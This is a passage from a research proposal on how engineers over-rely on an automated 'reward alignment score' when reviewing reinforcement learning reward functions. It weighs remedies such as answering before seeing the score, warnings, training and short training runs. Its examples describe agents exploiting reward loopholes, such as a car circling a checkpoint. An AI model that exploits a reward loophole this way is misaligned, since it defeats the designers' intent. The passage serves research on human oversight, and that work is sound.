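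How much an engineer should check also depends on whose interests count. An engineer who skips a check saves two minutes, but a patient may be injured by a badly trained robot as a result. Skipping the check could therefore be sensible for the engineer and still be a bad policy for the hospital. The proposed study pays participants a bonus for correct choices, which gives them a reason to check but can't reproduce these stakes. The study can therefore measure how much a misleading score worsens engineers' choices, but not whether they should have spent more time checking, because that depends on consequences outside the experiment.

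### Comparing reviewers with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to include these losses. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI's advice when it differs from the person's own judgement. They then calculate how often someone making the best possible use of the available information would follow the advice in those cases. People over-rely if they follow it more often than that.

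Suppose an engineer judges 200 pairs. The score is right on 180 and misleading on 20. Without the score, the engineer would judge 65% of each group correctly.

| | Engineer alone is right | Engineer alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score is right | 117 | 63 |
| Score misleads | 13 | 7 |

The engineer and the score disagree on 76 pairs, and the score is right on 63 of them. If nothing on the screen shows when the score is wrong, the ideal decision-maker follows it all 76 times and gets 180 pairs right. An engineer who follows the score blindly is therefore not over-relying by this definition, although they get 13 pairs wrong that they would have got right alone. But if an error on a misleading pair counts ten times as much as any other error, following the score in every disagreement gives a total penalty of 130, and ignoring it gives 63. The ideal decision-maker would then ignore the score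 whenever they disagreed with it, and an engineer who still followed it blindly would be over-relying to an extreme degree.

The calculation changes again if the misleading pairs contain visible defects, as they should in the proposed study. If all errors count equally, the ideal decision-maker follows the score in the 63 disagreements where it is right, rejects it in the other 13, and gets 193 pairs right. A real engineer might follow it 65 times, on 60 pairs where it is right and five where it misleads, and get 185 right. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall of eight into two parts. Someone who followed the score on the best 65 occasions would get 191 right, so following it too often loses two pairs, which they call reliance loss. The other six pairs are discrimination loss, which comes from following and rejecting the score on the wrong occasions.

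The distinction matters because telling this engineer to trust the score less would recover at most two of the eight pairs. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that people over-relied on the AI when it explained its answers. People followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss, which came mostly from following it on the wrong questions.

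They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using human judgement, and a study like that can't show much about whether people use advice well.

Guo and colleagues' measure has limits too. It depends on what an ideal decision-maker could have worked out, which is hard to know when every item is different. Their main analysis assumes that the ideal decision-maker could always tell whose answer was better. This gives the largest possible estimate of discrimination loss, but a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. The measure also requires each person's own judgement of each item, which the proposed study collects only from the unaided group. Researchers could calculate the measure for the additional group that answers twice.

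### How often the score can mislead before it does harm

A simpler calculation can show whether engineers are better off with the score overall. It needs their accuracy with and without the score, both on items where the score is right and on items where it misleads, along with how often the score misleads and how serious the errors are. The grid-world study provides two of the accuracies, 65% without the score and 93% with it. This example assumes that engineers are right on 65% of misleading items without the score and 25% with it.

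The score then adds 28 percentage points when it is right and takes away 40 when it misleads. If *m* is the share of pairs on which it misleads, the gains and losses balance when

$$0.28(1-m) = 0.40m$$

This gives *m* = 0.28/0.68, or about 41%. Below that, engineers make fewer errors in total with the score than without it.

Errors on misleading items may be more serious, for example if the score tends to fail on rare collisions. If each one costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the loss on the right-hand side becomes 0.40*km*, and the limit is

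$$m = \frac{0.28}{0.28 + 0.40k}$$

With *k* = 10, the limit falls to 0.28/4.28, or about 6.5%. The factor of ten is also an assumption. The table shows how the limits change with the assumed accuracy on misleading items.

| Correct with a misleading score | Limit if all errors cost the same | Limit if errors on misleading items cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58% | 12.3% |
| 25% | 41% | 6.5% |
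| 5% | 32% | 4.5% |

The higher limits are unsafe targets. Engineers would probably notice that a score was wrong on 41% of pairs and stop following it, so their accuracy would no longer match the assumptions. The limits for serious errors are more realistic, because engineers could easily fail to notice that a score is wrong on one pair in 15. The calculation leaves out the time the score saves and the chance that someone catches a bad choice by training an agent.

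Among the Lunar Lander functions, the score was misleading in about 15% of the clear comparisons. At that rate, and with the accuracies assumed here, the score would raise overall accuracy by about 18 points. It would do more harm than good only if an error on a misleading item were more than about four times as harmful as an ordinary error. The 15% is only a rough estimate, so a team should measure the rate on its own reward functions before relying on this result.

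Sampling error in the study would also make the limits less certain. With 36 engineers per group, the margin of error on the 40-point loss is about 14 points either way. Even if the 28-point gain were exact, the limit for errors that are ten times as harmful could be from about 5% to 10%.

Overreliance and net benefit are therefore separate findings, and a study should report both. If the score misleads on 5% of pairs, the assumed engineers lose 40 points of accuracy on those pairs, which is severe overreliance, but still gain almost 25 points overall. A hospital and a game studio could reasonably make opposite decisions about using the score from the same results. The study has to publish the gain when the score is right and the loss when it misleads, each with its margin of error, so that readers can factor in their own failure rates and how much harm an error would do.

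## Testing ways to keep reviewers checking

If engineers do rely too much on a reward alignment score, removing it would also make them lose its help in the many cases where it is right. A team could keep the score and change how reviewers use it, for example by having them judge the reward function before seeing the score, or train an agent with the function before approving it. A study should test each remedy in a separate group, because several that sounded sensible have failed in other fields, and most of those that worked had drawbacks.

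A richer display is the only remedy that has been tested on reward review. In the grid-world study, adding a plot of disagreements to the score hardly changed accuracy, but the study had few or no misleading pairs. The evidence for the other remedies comes from studies of mammograms, cockpits, a simulated spacecraft and pictures of meals.

Testing a remedy takes more people than detecting the harm. Suppose a misleading score lowers accuracy from 65% to 45%, and a remedy raises it to 55%. Under the assumptions used for the proposed study, detecting that gain would take about 131 engineers per group, compared with 32 for the original loss. Groups of 36 could reliably detect only a remedy that recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. Researchers should therefore test most remedies first on students who have taken a reinforcement learning course, then test the best one or two on working engineers.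 Every test also needs items on which the score is right, because a remedy that merely makes people distrust the score would lower their accuracy on those items.

### Judging before seeing the score

People who have to answer before seeing an aid's suggestion must look at the evidence without it first. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 untrained volunteers who searched mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20%, and left 20% unmarked. In one session, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, participants answered before seeing the marks and could then change their answer.

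| | Marks shown at once | Marks shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the mark was right | 6% | 11% |

False alarms did not differ significantly. The gain came mainly from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. The difference was not significant for unmarked cancers. This is discouraging for reward review, because a hidden loophole in a high-scoring reward function is much like an unmarked cancer.

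Judging first also made people miss more of the cancers that the software marked correctly, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. The published averages suggest that judging first would reduce total misses only if the software failed on more than about 15% to 26% of cancers. In this experiment it failed on 40%. The range is wide because it is unclear whether the overall averages weight the three kinds of cancer equally or by how often they occurred.

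Making the aid optional worked less well. In Kunar's other experiment, participants could ask for the marks after answering, and did so on only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared automatically (17% against 30%) but missed more cancers (32% against 26%). They were not significantly more likely to ask when the image contained a cancer. If a design tool shows the score only on request, engineers may likewise not ask for it when they need it.

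Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways to make people think before following an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

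| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs recovered 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people lost about five points when the AI was right. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so a simple delay may work as well as answering first.

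According to the abstract, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The detailed results support this less strongly, since average liking was 3.62 out of 5 for the three designs and 3.78 for immediate suggestions, and the difference was not significant. People who liked or trusted an interface more did tend to do worse when the AI was wrong. So expecting complaints isn't enough reason for a team to drop this remedy.

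The main drawback for reward review is the extra time. At the speeds measured in the grid-world study, judging 40 pairs without the score first would take at least 110 minutes, compared with 56 minutes with the score from the start. The proposed study could also test this remedy if the extra group that answers twice were large enough. Researchers would compare that group's final answers with those of the group that sees the score from the start.

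### Warning reviewers that the score can be wrong

A warning takes almost no effort to add, but a mild one may have no effect. In later experiments at the University of Warwick, untrained volunteers received one of two messages before they searched mammograms, either praising the software's marks or warning about them. In the first experiment, a warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer made no detectable difference.

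The next two experiments used a much stronger warning. Half of the participants read that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored, while the other half read that the marks were accurate and should be used. When half of the images contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers that had a mark in the wrong place. They also raised fewer false alarms over wrongly marked healthy images and missed no more of the correctly marked cancers. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. In both experiments, it made no significant difference to how many unmarked cancers participants missed. Every participant read one of the two messages, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to the encouragement to use the marks, not the warning.

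Explaining how the score fails would be more useful than telling engineers to ignore it, which would defeat the purpose of showing it. For instance, engineers could learn from a warning that a perfect score covers only the 12 trajectories on the screen and that a trained agent may earn more reward by doing something else. Everyone in the proposed study already learns that the score is sometimes wrong, so the test would be whether this specific explanation adds anything.

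### Training and a second reviewer

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, but Skitka found that training can reduce it. In her second flight experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs. The students received one of three kinds of training. Over four flights, the monitoring aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

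| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and here are the errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of omission and commission errors made a significant difference. Students who received it made about a third fewer commission errors, but still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. No training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Seeing a directive may have prompted students to check it, while they had no such prompt for unannounced events. If so, training might help engineers question a suspicious preference for one reward function without helping them look for a missing behaviour.

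The word "Verify" appeared with every directive for half of the students, but it had no effect. It didn't indicate which directives were wrong, so students had little reason to keep noticing it. A permanent "check the code" label beside every alignment score would have the same weakness.

Pairs did no better than individuals. But both members of a pair saw the same aid, and the second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so this was a poor test of whether adding an attentive, independent reviewer helps. Kunar cites earlier experiments in which two people reading the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one person did.

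A study of reward review should therefore test mixed pairs, in which only one engineer sees the score. Suppose engineers choose wrongly on 55% of misleading items with the score and 35% without it, and that their errors are independent. Two engineers who both see the score would agree on the wrong function on 30% of these items, compared with 19% for a mixed pair. However, mixed pairs would have more disagreements to settle when the score is right. If engineers choose correctly on 93% of those items with the score and 65% without it, a mixed pair would disagree on 37% of them, compared with 13% for two engineers who both see the score. In practice, some defects are hard for everyone, so both kinds of pair would agree on more wrong answers than this calculation suggests.

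### Practice with a score that fails

Experiencing an aid's failure can do more to keep people checking than hearing that it could fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students on a simulated life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. All the students heard that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it then missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

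In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned students had learned from one real failure roughly what the others had learned in practice, though engineers at work may never get that chance.

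The benefit applied only to the kind of failure the students had practised. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

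About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Practice should therefore include an explanation of how the available evidence shows each mistake.

Engineers would probably need to practise with each of the main causes of score error. The proposed study could test this with little extra work, because its reliable run already includes ten choices with feedback. For one group, the score could be misleading on two of those ten, the same share as in Bahner's training. If both practice items contain a loophole missing from the sample, the later items would show whether practice also helps with other defects, such as a collision ranked too high.

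Practice uses up misleading items that researchers could otherwise use for testing. It may also make the score seem less reliable than it is. If the score fails on 20% of practice items but only 5% of real pairs, engineers may learn to reject it when it is right.

### Showing more than the score

A display can show reviewers the evidence, so that checking takes less effort. Three additions seem worth testing, and each exposes different mistakes.

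The simplest addition is a list of the pairs on which the reward function and the expert disagree, with the most serious first. The expert would label each trajectory by its worst outcome, such as an injury, a collision or a rough ride. A pair in which the reward function ranked a collision too high would then come first, even if its alignment score were 0.97. The plot in the grid-world study did not sort disagreements by severity.

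This list cannot show behaviour that nobody sampled, and a reviewer may take an empty list as approval. The display should therefore read "No disagreements among the 12 sampled trajectories" rather than "No problems found".

Adding an uncertainty range would show how much the score depends on the sample. If 12 of 15 randomly drawn pairs agree, the score is 0.6, but a 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With the same score from 148 pairs, the range would run from about 0.5 to 0.7. Even a perfect score from 15 pairs is compatible with a true score of about 0.6. These figures assume the pairs are independent, so pairs taken from a single ranking of 12 trajectories need a different calculation.

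When reviewers choose between two functions, the display should also show the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Even a gap as large as 0.87 to 0.47 on the same 15 pairs may come from only three pairs, all in favour of the first function. If two equally good functions differed on three pairs, one of them would win all three 25% of the time.

The evidence on whether people use such information is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which signs of uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI. In the meal experiment, some participants also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them and people who saw only the explanation. A range for an alignment score would cover only chance variation in the sample, but people could misread it as covering every kind of error. A reward function with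 a loophole could still have a high score and a narrow range.

The display has to show which behaviours the sample lacks in order to expose the loophole. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories with clearly different behaviours, and suggest human demonstrations as another source of trajectories. A display could list the kinds of behaviour in the sample beside a checklist of known failures, but the checklist would omit any failure that nobody had thought of.

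Comparing the sample with the code would require less foresight. For the racing function with the checkpoint loophole, the display could show this:

| Part of the reward | Most times in any sampled trajectory | Limit in the code |
|---|---|---|
| +5 for finishing | 1 | 1 |
| +1 for crossing a checkpoint | 3 | None |

A reviewer who sees "None" can notice the problem even if nobody has imagined a car circling a checkpoint. This method works for short reward functions with countable parts, but not for a neural network. It would also raise false alarms, because many harmless rewards have no limit in the code.

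This table compares what the three additions, and a short training run, can expose.

| Why the score is wrong | Disagreements, gravest first | Uncertainty range | What the sample lacks | Short training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample omits a loophole | No | No | Often | If the agent finds it |
| The expert made a mistake | Only if a candidate disagrees with it | No | No | If someone measures what the expert could not see |
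| A grave disagreement counts as one pair | Yes | No | No | If the failure is common |
| The small sample is unrepresentative | No | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| The reward is too sparse | Only if the list includes ties | No | No | Yes, but slow learning can look the same |

The proposed study already has a group that sees a list of disagreements. Adding the range and the account of missing behaviours to the same screen would show whether all three together help, but not which of them helps, and it would give engineers more to read. Testing them in separate groups would show which ones help, and students could take part in those groups first.

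### A short training run before approval

Training an agent is the most direct check, because the agent may find a loophole that neither the expert nor the reviewer thought of. A single run before approval takes much less time than training after every change, which Muslimani and colleagues considered too slow for interactive use. No study has tested whether a short training run stops engineers from relying too much on an alignment score.

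The new trajectories can also make the score more informative. Suppose a short run produces the car that circles a checkpoint. Adding it to 11 trajectories on which the reward function and the expert agree lowers the overall score only to 0.70. A separate score for the 11 pairs that include it would be −0.82, and showing that score too would make the failure much harder to overlook.

If a training run is too short, engineers can miss a loophole that the agent would find later, or reject a good reward function because the agent learns slowly from it. Researchers can measure how often both errors occur before involving any engineers. They have to train agents on every candidate reward function to build the test items anyway, so they can save copies of the agents from early in training and check how often the early behaviour matches the final result.

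One group in the study could then watch clips of these partly trained agents before choosing. The clips should appear only after a delay, or cost part of the participant's bonus, because people would use a free, instant check more often than one that takes an hour at work. Researchers should also compare a required run with an optional one, since an engineer who sees a score of 1 has little apparent reason to wait for an optional run.
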